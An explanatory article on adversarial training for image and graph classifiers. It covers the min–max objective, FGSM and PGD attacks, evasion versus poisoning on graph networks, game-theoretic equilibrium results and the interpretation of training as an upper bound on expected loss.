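# Adversarial training as a game and as an upper bound on expected loss, from image classifiers to graph models

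## Adversarial examples, worst-case loss and graph models

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model so that small, deliberate changes to an input do not change its prediction. The training algorithm alters each training input, within set limits, to raise the model's current loss, and then trains the model on the altered version. Researchers developed the method mainly for image classifiers and later applied it to models that classify the nodes of a network, such as papers in a citation database or accounts on a social platform. Since 2014 it has had two standard interpretations, as a game between a model and an attacker and as a way to minimize an upper bound on the model's expected loss.

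### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed list of classes. For a greyscale image, the input $x$ is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and the classes might be the ten digits. A neural network with parameters $\theta$ computes a probability for every class and predicts the class with the highest probability. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly those probabilities fit the true label $y$. It is usually cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over a training set by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how the loss changes with each parameter and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it.

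A low average loss over the data does not guarantee a low loss at points very close to the data. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a network could classify an image correctly and then misclassify a copy that looked the same to a person. They called such altered inputs adversarial examples. To find them, they searched for the smallest alteration $r$ to an image $x$, measured by Euclidean length, that moves $x + r$ into a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Adversarial training instead fixes how large the alteration may be and searches within that limit for the highest loss.

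The perturbation set contains every altered version of an input that the attacker may choose. For images, each pixel can usually change by at most $\epsilon$ in either direction, independently of the others. The alteration $\delta$ must therefore satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where the norm is the size of the largest single change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) motivated this limit by sensor precision. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier's output should not depend on changes smaller than that.

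Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of 784 pixels, and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.5. Changing one pixel by 0.01 shifts the sum by 0.005 on average. Changing every pixel by 0.01, each in the direction of its weight's sign, shifts the sum by $0.01 \times 0.5 \times 784 = 3.92$. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this effect the main cause of adversarial examples, and argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

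The perturbation set also assumes that no allowed change turns a 3 into an 8, because the altered image keeps the label of the original. The set excludes many changes that people would barely notice. A slightly rotated image, for example, can lie far outside the box of per-pixel changes. This is partly why *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) calls for richer notions of perceptual similarity.

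### The worst-case objective

Mądry and colleagues put the aim of adversarial training into one line:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation holds the parameters fixed and, for one input and its label, searches the perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$ for the alteration $\delta$ that gives the highest loss. The loss that a perfect search would reach is the worst-case loss at that input. The outer minimisation chooses the parameters that make the average worst-case loss over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ as small as possible. Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker picks a separate alteration for each input, given the current parameters.

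Nobody has access to the whole distribution, so in practice the average runs over a finite training set. Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture course at EPFL in Lausanne, writes the finite version as an approximation to the one above:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

With cross-entropy, a loss below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ means that the model assigns the true class a probability above one half, so its prediction is correct. If the worst-case loss at some input is below 0.69, no allowed alteration of that input changes the prediction, whatever method the attacker uses. This is a much stronger property than surviving a list of known attacks, which is why Mądry and colleagues start from the objective and treat particular attacks as attempts to solve it.

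Mądry and colleagues trace this form back to the statistician Abraham Wald, and Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) still call it the "standard min–max formulation" in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*. For a neural network, the loss can have many separate peaks as $\delta$ varies and many separate valleys as $\theta$ varies, so a procedure that only follows the local slope may stop at a peak or valley that isn't the best one.

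### The training loop, FGSM and PGD

In practice, then, adversarial training approximates the objective with a loop:

1. Take a batch of training inputs with their labels.
2. Attack the current model: for each input, search the perturbation set for an alteration that gives a high loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at the attacked inputs, and take one descent step.
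4. Throw the attacked inputs away, take the next batch, and attack the updated model.

Step 4 matters because an alteration that raised the loss a thousand updates ago may barely affect the present model. Szegedy and colleagues keep a pool of adversarial examples and continuously replace a random part of it. Goodfellow and colleagues generate new ones against the current model throughout training, and their objective gives a weight of one half each to the loss on the original input and the loss on the attacked input. The objective of Mądry and colleagues includes only the loss on the attacked input.

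Step 3 treats the attacked inputs as constants, so the descent step adjusts the parameters to the alterations the attacker has just found and does not account for how the attacker would respond to the new parameters.

For step 2 the cheapest common method is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. Near $x$ the loss is roughly its current value plus $g\cdot\delta$, where $g=\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. If each entry of $\delta$ may be at most $\epsilon$ in size, the product $g\cdot\delta$ is largest when every pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its own gradient entry. That gives

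$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The function $\operatorname{sgn}$ returns $+1$ for a positive entry, $-1$ for a negative one and 0 for zero, so finding the perturbation takes only one gradient computation. The resulting perturbation exactly maximizes the linear approximation of the loss, but how well it maximizes the loss itself depends on how accurate that approximation is across the whole box.

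Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. For per-pixel limits, the projection clips each pixel to its allowed range. For example, if a pixel has value 0.40, a limit of 0.10 and a step size of 0.04, and its gradient entry stays positive, PGD moves it to 0.44, then 0.48, then 0.52, which the projection clips to 0.50. FGSM would move it to 0.50 in one step. The two methods can give different results when the gradient's sign changes along the way, because PGD can reverse the pixel's direction at a later step, while FGSM takes only one step. PGD is called "descent",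 although it increases the loss, because it is descent on the negative of the loss. Mądry and colleagues also start PGD from random points in the perturbation set, so that different runs explore different parts of it.

Mafi and colleagues note that running $k$ attack steps inside every parameter update multiplies the computation for that update by $k$, and that this accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training.

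### Two interpretations of one formula

Goodfellow and colleagues briefly offer both interpretations, without proof, after describing how they trained their networks. They describe the procedure as "minimizing the worst case error when the data is perturbed by an adversary". They interpret this as "learning to play an adversarial game", or equally as reducing "an upper bound on the expected cost" over noisy inputs, where the noise on each pixel is uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.

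Both glosses describe the same min–max formula. They differ in what they claim about it.

The game interpretation has two players, a learner who chooses the parameters to make the loss low and an attacker who chooses the alterations to make it high. In the formula, the learner first commits to $\theta$, and the attacker then responds to that $\theta$. Anyone who takes the game seriously has to say what each player knows and wants, and whether the alternating steps of the training loop resemble the game in the formula, where the learner moves only once.

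The bound interpretation doesn't require an attacker. For fixed parameters, the worst-case loss can't be lower than the average loss over random alterations from the same set, because a maximum is never below an average. The claim is that training keeps the worst-case loss small, and it makes just as much sense if nobody chose the alterations, for example if a dusty lens caused them.

If the attack in step 2 stops short of the true maximum, the consequence depends on whether we interpret training as a game or as a bound. It is still a game, though played against a weak opponent. But the loss that the loop computes is now below the worst-case loss, so it is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the expected loss.

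### Graphs and the models that read them

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) describes Cora, a standard test case, as a citation network with 2,708 documents as nodes, 5,429 citation links as edges, and seven classes. Each node has a feature vector, which in Cora has 1,433 entries that record the words in the document. Stacking these vectors gives the feature matrix $X$. The adjacency matrix $A$ records the edges, with $A_{ij}=1$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise. Kipf and Welling ignore the direction of citations, so $A$ is symmetric.

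The task is node classification. The model is given the classes of a few nodes (20 per class in Kipf and Welling's setup) and predicts the rest. Some models label whole graphs instead, but most work on attacks and defences concerns nodes, according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li et al., 2020).

A graph neural network, or GNN, combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. In the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling, one layer computes a new vector for node $i$ as

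$$h_i' = \operatorname{ReLU}\Big(W\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}(i)}\frac{h_j}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\Big)$$

The set $\mathcal{N}(i)$ contains the neighbours of $i$ and $i$ itself, and $d_i$ is its size. The layer scales the vectors of these nodes, adds them up, multiplies the sum by a matrix $W$ of learned weights, and sets negative entries to zero (ReLU). The sum is close to an average, with less weight on neighbours that have many links. The standard model stacks two layers and turns the final values into class probabilities, so the prediction for a node depends on everything up to two links away. Training minimises cross-entropy over the labelled nodes.

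An edge flip adds a missing edge or deletes an existing one. For example, nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and have no other links, and each has a single feature with value 1. The sum for $i$ is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$. If an attacker links $i$ to an isolated node $k$ whose feature is $-1$, the set around $i$ grows to three nodes, and the sum becomes $\tfrac13+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}=\tfrac13$. The false neighbour has the same weight as the real one. The sum for $j$ also falls, from 1 to about 0.91, even though the attacker did not change $j$ or its edges, because $i$ now has more neighbours and so contributes less.

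Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, write any set of flips as a symmetric matrix $S$ of zeros and ones, with $S_{ij}=1$ where the attacker flips the pair $i,j$. The altered graph is

$$A' = A + C\circ S$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry, and $C$ holds $+1$ for each pair without an edge, $-1$ for each pair with one, and 0 on the diagonal. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, each of which the attacker could in principle flip, so a budget caps how many flips are allowed.

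Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, call changes to $A$ structure attacks and changes to $X$ feature attacks. They also distinguish the target node, whose prediction the attacker wants to change, from the nodes the attacker controls. To change the prediction for an image, an attacker alters that image, but on a graph a fraudster can hijack a few accounts and use them to change the classification of another account he can't access.

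The min–max objective carries over with one visible change. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\tilde{\mathcal{G}}\in\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{G})}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{\mathcal{G}})_i,\,y_i\big)$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the clean graph, $\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{G})$ is the set of altered graphs that the attacker may choose from, $f_\theta(\tilde{\mathcal{G}})_i$ is the model's prediction for node $i$ on the altered graph, $\ell$ is the loss at one node, and $m$ is the number of labelled nodes. The maximum now stands outside the sum. All the nodes share one graph, so the attacker has to find a single altered graph that is bad for the labelled nodes taken together. The loop is the same as before: in each iteration Gosch and colleagues attack the current model to obtain a new graph, and train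 on that.

### Evasion and poisoning

Attacks also differ in when they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained model whose parameters stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the data before training, so the model is fitted to corrupted data. The distinction also applies outside graph models, and NIST, the US standards institute, lists both among the main classes of attack on machine learning.

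Jin and colleagues distinguish evasion from poisoning by the graph $G'$ on which the model is trained. In both, the attacker looks for an altered graph $\hat{G}$ on which the model does badly. The attack is evasion if $G'$ is the clean graph and poisoning if $G'$ is $\hat{G}$. Poisoning is harder for the attacker because each candidate change to the graph also changes the trained model.

In the usual setup for learning on graphs, called transductive learning, the nodes that need a prediction are already in the graph during training, with only their labels missing. Zügner and colleagues point out that an attacker who tampers with these test nodes before training therefore also tampers with the training data.

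Adversarial training is a defence against evasion. The learner alters the training data itself, knows the originals, and keeps the correct labels. A poisoning attack also results in training on altered data, but someone else makes the changes, and the learner may have no clean copy for comparison.

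## Adversarial training as a two-player game

To write the min–max objective as a game, let the learner's strategy be a choice of parameters $\theta$, and let the attacker's strategy be a rule $a$ that assigns each labelled input $(x,y)$ an alteration $a(x,y)$ from the perturbation set. When both have chosen, the learner pays the attacker the average loss

$$J(\theta,a)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,\,x+a(x,y),\,y)\big]$$

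The game is zero-sum because whatever one player loses, the other gains. It is also a Stackelberg game, because the learner commits to $\theta$ first and the attacker then responds knowing $\theta$. If both play optimally, the learner's loss is $\min_\theta\max_a J(\theta,a)$.

Mądry and colleagues take the maximum inside the average, while here the attacker maximises the average itself. The two values are equal because the attacker's best rule picks the alteration that maximises the loss at each input. A rigorous proof takes some care because, as Pydi and Jog (2022) pointed out in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, for some classifiers the set of inputs an attacker can push into error is so irregular that it has no well-defined probability. They worked out conditions under which the competing definitions of worst-case loss agree.

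The attacker in this game knows the parameters and the true label of every input. This assumption favors the attacker, which makes the game a useful model of security. An attacker who knows less still picks a rule from the same set, and so can't do more damage than the informed one. So if the worst-case loss is small, the learner doesn't need to know whether real attackers have stolen the weights or can only send queries.

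The formula defines the learner's loss. Treating the problem as a game adds the attacker's side, so one can ask what happens if the attacker has to commit first or if either player chooses at random. The answers have produced limits on how well any classifier can perform and a partial explanation of why one attack often fools several models.

### From Wald's statistician to image classifiers

The mathematics is older than machine learning. In the 1940s Abraham Wald described statistical inference as a zero-sum game in which a statistician picks a decision rule, nature picks the true state of the world, and the statistician incurs the expected loss. A minimax rule minimizes the expected loss in the worst state. The statistician uses it as a precaution, without predicting that nature will act like an opponent trying to cause losses.

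*Adversarial Classification* by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) models an opponent with real motives, using spam as its main example. The filter's payoff rises with correct decisions and falls with each feature it measures, while the spammer's payoff rises when a message gets through and falls with each change to the message. The game is not zero-sum, because the filter doesn't gain what the spammer loses by rewording a message. Dalvi and colleagues worked out the spammer's best reply to an ordinary filter, and then the filter's best reply to that.

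In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer modelled attack and defence as a Stackelberg game, which made the order of moves explicit. Early game models usually made restrictive assumptions, such as a convex loss or an attacker with finitely many strategies.

Mądry and colleagues have no separate payoffs at all, only one shared loss. This is the pessimistic choice for the learner, since an attacker with some other aim still picks from the same perturbation set and can't push the loss above its maximum. It can also be wasteful, because the learner prepares for attacks that no spammer would pay for. (Whether one shared loss is the right thing to train on is a separate dispute.)

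"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (Madry et al.) calls its objective a "saddle point problem". In game theory, a saddle point is an equilibrium. The paper's guarantee against every allowed attack does not require an equilibrium, because it concerns only the learner's worst-case loss.

### Who moves first

Suppose the attacker has to commit to a rule and the learner replies. The learner then pays $\max_a\min_\theta J(\theta,a)$, and this is never more than before. For any $\theta$ and any $a$,

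$$\min_{\theta'}J(\theta',a)\;\le\;J(\theta,a)\;\le\;\max_{a'}J(\theta,a')$$

The left end does not depend on $\theta$ and the right end does not depend on $a$, so even the largest left end is at most the smallest right end:

$$\max_{a}\min_{\theta}J(\theta,a)\;\le\;\min_{\theta}\max_{a}J(\theta,a)$$

Moving second is never a disadvantage. (Poisoning has this reversed order.)

A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(\theta^*,a^*)$ from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In a zero-sum game, such a pair exists exactly when the two sides of the inequality are equal and each player has a choice that guarantees the common value. The learner could then reveal $\theta^*$ before the adversary chooses without increasing its loss.

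The Stackelberg interpretation doesn't need an equilibrium, because even when the inequality is strict, some parameters have a lower worst-case loss than others. The learner can look for the parameters with the lowest.

A small game shows how much the loss can differ between the two orders of play. There is one input. The learner chooses between two classifiers, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the attacker chooses between two alterations, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Each classifier fails under exactly one alteration, a different one for each classifier, and a failure gives a loss of 1.

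| | $a_1$ | $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| $f_2$ | 0 | 1 |

If the learner commits to $f_1$, the attacker plays $a_1$, and if the learner commits to $f_2$, the attacker plays $a_2$, so the learner loses 1 in both cases and the min–max value is 1. If the attacker has to commit to a single alteration, the learner picks the classifier that withstands it and loses 0. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because the learner gains by switching whenever the loss is 1 and the attacker gains by switching whenever it is 0.

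If the learner picks $f_1$ with probability $p$, its expected loss is $p$ under attack $a_1$ and $1-p$ under $a_2$. The larger of these is at least 1/2, and it equals 1/2 when $p=1/2$. Similarly, an attacker who picks each attack with probability 1/2 guarantees an expected loss of 1/2 whatever the learner does. These two strategies form a mixed-strategy equilibrium with value 1/2.

The loss falls from 1 to 1/2 only if the attacker must choose before he learns the result of the coin toss, though he may know the probabilities. If the learner tosses the coin and lets the attacker inspect the selected classifier before choosing, the loss is 1 again.

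### When an equilibrium exists

The two-by-two game is an instance of a general result. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let the learner choose a probability distribution over parameters and let the attacker move each input at random within a distance $\epsilon$. They proved that the order of moves then makes no difference to the value, under fairly mild conditions:

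- The inputs come from a complete, separable metric space in which closed balls are compact, such as ordinary Euclidean space, and the number of labels is finite.
- The loss lies between 0 and some fixed maximum.
- For fixed parameters, the loss is upper semi-continuous in the input, which means that its value at a point is never below the limit of its values at nearby points.

Under these conditions, the attacker has an optimal strategy and the learner has strategies arbitrarily close to optimal, so an approximate equilibrium exists. An exact equilibrium exists if the parameter set is also compact and the loss is lower semi-continuous in the parameters, or if the learner mixes over a finite list of classifiers.

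For two-class networks with continuous activation functions, the number of errors satisfies the basic conditions if a tie counts as an error. Cross-entropy satisfies them only if the probability of the true class stays above some positive constant, because otherwise the loss has no upper bound.

Meunier and colleagues showed that the value of the randomised game equals the highest expected loss an attacker can guarantee by moving first with a random attack. The best fixed classifier's expected loss under attack is at least this value, and any difference is how much the learner could reduce that loss by randomising.

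Their example uses three points on a line. Half of the data has label $-1$ and sits at 0. The other half has label $+1$ and is split equally between $-1$ and $1$. The attacker can move any point by at most 1. Classifier $f_1$ predicts $+1$ to the left of $-1/2$ and $-1$ elsewhere, and $f_2$ predicts $+1$ to the right of $1/2$ and $-1$ elsewhere.

Each classifier misclassifies a quarter of the data without an attack and all of it under attack. Against $f_1$, for example, the attacker moves the points at 0 to $-1$ and the points at $-1$ to 0, and $f_1$ already misclassifies the points at 1.

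Choosing between $f_1$ and $f_2$ by a fair coin toss reduces the loss to 3/4, because only one of the two classifiers can misclassify a point moved away from 0. If the attacker always moved the points at 0 to the right, the learner could always use $f_1$ and reduce the loss to 1/2, so the attacker has to randomise the direction too.

This example is a weaker argument for randomised classifiers than it appears, because the learner has only two classifiers to choose from, and both are bad. A third classifier that always answers $-1$ misclassifies only the half of the data with label $+1$ under any attack, so its worst-case loss is 1/2, which is lower than the coin toss achieves.

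No classifier can do better than 1/2, because the attacker can move every point with label $+1$ to 0 and leave the rest where they are. All inputs are then identical and the two labels are equally common, so every classifier is wrong half the time on average. The constant classifier and this attack form an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes.

Pydi and Jog proved that this happens in general when the learner may use any classifier, so it can assign label $+1$ to any measurable region. Their theorem covers two-class problems in which the loss counts errors and the attacker can move each input in $\mathbb{R}^d$ by at most $\epsilon$ in some norm. The game then has the same value whichever player moves first, and it has an equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning that neither player randomises.

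When the classes are equally common, the value has a simple form:

$$\text{value}=\tfrac12\big(1-D_\epsilon\big)$$

$D_\epsilon$ is the share of one class left without a partner after we pair as much of it as possible with points of the other class at most $2\epsilon$ away. The limit is $2\epsilon$ because the attacker can move both members of such a pair to their midpoint, where no classifier can tell them apart. In the example on the line, every point has a partner, so $D_\epsilon=0$ and the value is 1/2.

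Pydi and Jog extended the equality to other complete, separable spaces in which any two points have a midpoint, but for these spaces they could guarantee only approximate equilibria. The extension doesn't cover an attacker who edits a graph's edges, because if distance is the number of edge flips, two graphs that differ by one edge have no graph halfway between them.

Training minimises a smooth surrogate loss, which a theorem about the number of errors does not cover. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) proves a minimax theorem for surrogate losses with two classes. The loss has the form $\phi(y f(x))$, where $y$ is $-1$ or $+1$ and $f(x)$ is the classifier's score. The function $\phi$ must be non-negative, non-increasing and lower semi-continuous, and must fall to zero as $y f(x)$ goes to infinity, but it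 need not be convex. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, meets these conditions.

If the learner can use any Borel-measurable function as the score, moving first is again no disadvantage, and both players have optimal strategies. But the optimal score may be infinite at some inputs, so a real network might only approach it.

*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) derives the count-of-errors theorem from the surrogate theorem. It uses a surrogate that is never below the count of errors but has the same lowest attainable value under the optimal attack. The worst-case error of the optimal function lies between these two equal values, so it equals both.

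Frank and Niles-Weed also concluded that every optimal attack in their game is a best reply to every optimal classifier. They offered this as a possible explanation of transfer attacks, in which an alteration designed for one network fools another, since the attack may depend more on the data than on the model. The theorem applies to classifiers that minimise the worst-case loss, so extending the explanation to trained networks requires assuming that they come close to this minimum. Frank and Niles-Weed left open how to compute the optimal attacks.

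According to *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), the best classifier is unique exactly when some optimal attack leaves no appreciable share of the data at inputs where both labels are equally likely. Uniqueness here ignores differences between classifiers that don't affect the worst-case error. The example on the line fits this result, since always answering $-1$ and always answering $+1$ do equally well.

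### A game without a pure equilibrium

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They proved that their game has no equilibrium in pure strategies and that some mixture of classifiers beats any fixed one. Their setting also has two classes, and the learner may use the sign of any continuous function, which is still a very large set of classifiers.

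The difference lies in the attacker's payoff. Pinot and colleagues considered it unrealistic that an attacker could alter every image a self-driving car might ever see and lose nothing by pointless alterations. So they kept the limit $\epsilon$ and added a penalty:

$$\text{payoff}=\text{error rate}-\lambda\,\Omega(a),\qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

Here $\Omega(a)$ is either the share of points the attacker moves or the average distance he moves them. The non-existence theorem holds for both.

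When the penalty is on the share of points moved, the attacker moves only the points that he can push across the decision boundary. In the strip within $\epsilon$ of the boundary on the $+1$ side, he moves every point with label $+1$ across the boundary and leaves the points with label $-1$ alone, because the classifier already gets them wrong. Only points with label $-1$ remain in the strip, so the learner's best response is to classify the strip as $-1$. That moves the boundary, and the attacker's old rule is no longer his best response. The same argument applies to every pair of strategies, so none is an equilibrium.

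Without the penalty, the attacker has no reason to leave points far from the boundary unchanged. Pinot and colleagues described what they called a trivial and pathological equilibrium for this case. The attacker shifts two bell curves on a line, one for each class, towards each other, and the best boundary stays where it was. Pydi and Jog studied the game without the penalty and attributed the difference between their result and the earlier one to the penalty.

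Whether randomising over classifiers helps the learner depends on the game. In the game of Pydi and Jog, no mixture can beat the best fixed classifier. Against the equilibrium attack, a mixture's error is the average of its members' errors, and none of these is below the value of the game. Mixing can help if the learner has a restricted set of classifiers, as in the theorem of Meunier and colleagues, or if the game penalises the attacker. In the penalised game, a transferable attack, designed for all classifiers, is always worse than one tailored to a known classifier.

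Pinot and colleagues prove that a defender can improve on any fixed classifier $h_1$ by mixing it with a second classifier $h_2$. The defender trains $h_2$ as the best reply to the attacker's best reply to $h_1$, then chooses between the two classifiers at random, giving $h_1$ a probability above both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. Under the penalty on the share of points, the mixture has a strictly lower worst-case payoff than $h_1$.

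That payoff counts the attacker's penalty as the learner's gain, which keeps the game zero-sum. The theorem can mislead a learner who cares only about errors, because the payoff can also fall when the attacker moves more points, even if the number of errors does not drop.

Their experiments did measure accuracy directly. They trained $h_1$ adversarially, trained $h_2$ on images altered to fool $h_1$, and mixed the two with weights 0.8 and 0.2. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the mixture classified 55% of images correctly under a PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83% to 80%.

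Meunier and colleagues found a much smaller gain on the same data. They trained mixtures of up to four networks and reported an improvement of a little over one percentage point, using the better of two runs for each setup. Two networks took about four times as long to train as one, and four took about twelve times as long.

The two experiments used different training methods and attacks, so their gains are not directly comparable. Accuracy under attack is optimistic in both, since a stronger attack could only lower it. Pinot and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not provide certified accuracy. The theoretical case for mixtures is therefore stronger than the evidence from these experiments.

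### Lower limits on the game's value

Any attack chosen in advance gives a lower bound on the game's value. If the learner can't bring the loss below 0.3 against one particular attack, then no classifier has a worst-case loss below 0.3. This is the min–max inequality again, and solving the attacker's side of the game gives the best such bound.

Pydi and Jog's formula gives this limit for two classes and a loss that counts errors. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the approach to any number of classes and to a range of convex losses that includes cross-entropy. The learner in that paper may use any measurable function that turns inputs into class probabilities. Every neural network used for this task is such a function, so the limit applies whatever the network's size or training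 method.

For $n$ training inputs and cross-entropy, the problem is to choose numbers $\psi_1,\dots,\psi_n$ between 0 and 1:

$$\min_{\psi}\;-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\psi_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{i\in A}\psi_i\le 1$$

The constraint applies to every group $A$ of inputs with different labels whose perturbation sets share at least one point.

Let $\psi_i$ be the lowest probability that a classifier gives the true class anywhere in the perturbation set of input $i$. Suppose a cat image and a dog image can both be perturbed into the same image. A classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 there can give "dog" at most 0.3, so the two worst-case probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Every classifier satisfies these constraints, so its worst-case loss is at least the minimum loss over all values of $\psi$ that satisfy them. García Trillos and García Trillos proved that the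 learner's optimal value equals this minimum.

If two inputs of different classes overlap in this way and nothing else does, the best choice for both is $\psi=1/2$, which gives each a loss of $\ln 2\approx0.69$. If three classes share a point, each input gets $\psi=1/3$ and a loss of $\ln 3\approx1.10$. Counting errors also gives a lower bound on cross-entropy, but a weaker one, at 0.5 for the pair instead of the sharp bound of 0.69.

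Checking every group takes a lot of computation, so García Trillos and García Trillos also solved versions that consider groups of at most two or three classes. Leaving out constraints can only lower the minimum, so the result is still a valid lower bound. In the three-class case above, a solver that checks only pairs would return 0.69 instead of 1.10.

The tests used 200 images of handwritten digits, 50 each of 1, 4, 7 and 9. The bound rose with $\epsilon$, as expected, and the restriction to small groups made little difference when $\epsilon$ was small. With per-pixel limits and a large $\epsilon$, the solver did not converge for cross-entropy within the allowed number of iterations. In that setting, a loss between cross-entropy and the error count still gave a usable bound.

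A limit for 200 images applies to those images and is little evidence about handwritten digits in general. The limit is zero if no two perturbation sets of differently labelled images intersect, because some classifier can then have a worst-case loss arbitrarily close to zero on that sample. In that case, a network's high worst-case loss on the same images comes from its architecture or training rather than from the images.

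### A deployed network is one fixed model

A deployed image classifier is usually a single network with fixed weights that always gives the same answer for the same input. Critics of the game interpretation can fairly object that a mixed equilibrium describes a learner that doesn't exist in practice, and that the equality between the two orders of moves then has no bearing on the deployed classifier.

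The simplest reply is to treat adversarial training as a Stackelberg game rather than a Nash game. A company that publishes a network commits to a strategy, and an attacker who downloads it responds with full knowledge of that strategy. The min–max formula has the same order of moves. The learner looks for the fixed parameters with the lowest worst-case loss, and this problem makes sense whether or not a Nash equilibrium exists.

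A stronger reply uses the theorems of Pydi and Jog and of Frank and Niles-Weed. For two classes and an attacker who faces no penalty, the learner can do as well with a single fixed classifier as with any mixture. This reply assumes that the available networks can come close to the best classifier. Frank and Niles-Weed hoped this was true because neural networks can represent a very wide range of functions, but they didn't prove it. Even if a good network exists, alternating attack and descent steps may not find it.

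One can also make the product randomise by keeping several networks on the server and drawing one independently for each query. This is technically easy, but it protects less than the value of the game suggests if an attacker can try again. Suppose an altered image fools only the network with weight 0.2, as in the mixture that Pinot and colleagues built. Each attempt has a 20% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 89%. The average loss per query is the right payoff for a road sign that each car passes once, but if a fraudster can resubmit the same document repeatedly, the learner's real loss is closer to that of a game in which every network in the mixture has to withstand the attack.

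## Adversarial training as minimising an upper bound on expected loss

The upper-bound interpretation of adversarial training also covers unintended changes, such as sensor noise or the pixel shifts that file compression causes. Engineers rarely know the exact distribution of these errors, but they often know their maximum size, which is all the bound requires.

### A maximum is never below an average

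Fix the parameters $\theta$ and one input $x$ with label $y$, and let $q$ be any probability distribution over the perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$. No alteration in $\mathcal{S}$ gives a loss above the worst-case loss, so the average over $q$ can't be above it either:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim q}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

Averaging both sides over the data gives the same inequality for the whole training objective.

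Goodfellow and colleagues mentioned only uniform noise, but the argument uses no property of $q$. It also covers noise correlated between pixels and noise that depends on the image or its label. The strongest argument for the bound interpretation is that a learner who reduces the worst-case loss to 0.3 has an expected noisy loss of at most 0.3 under every one of these distributions, without knowing which one is real.

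If $q$ puts all its probability on the unaltered input, the left side is the ordinary loss on clean data, so the worst-case loss is an upper bound on that too. The two sides are equal when $q$ puts all its probability on the worst alteration, so no smaller bound holds for every $q$. The bound doesn't cover noise that can fall outside the perturbation set, such as Gaussian noise, which can be arbitrarily large.

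The inequality also requires the true maximum, but the attacks used in training give only a lower bound on it, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes.

### Logistic regression, where the maximum is exact

The worst case has a simple formula for logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the pixels through a fixed curve to get a probability. Let the label $y$ be $-1$ or $+1$, and let the margin be $m=y(w\cdot x+b)$, where $x$ holds the pixels, $w$ holds their weights and $b$ is a constant. The margin is positive when the prediction is correct, and the cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$.

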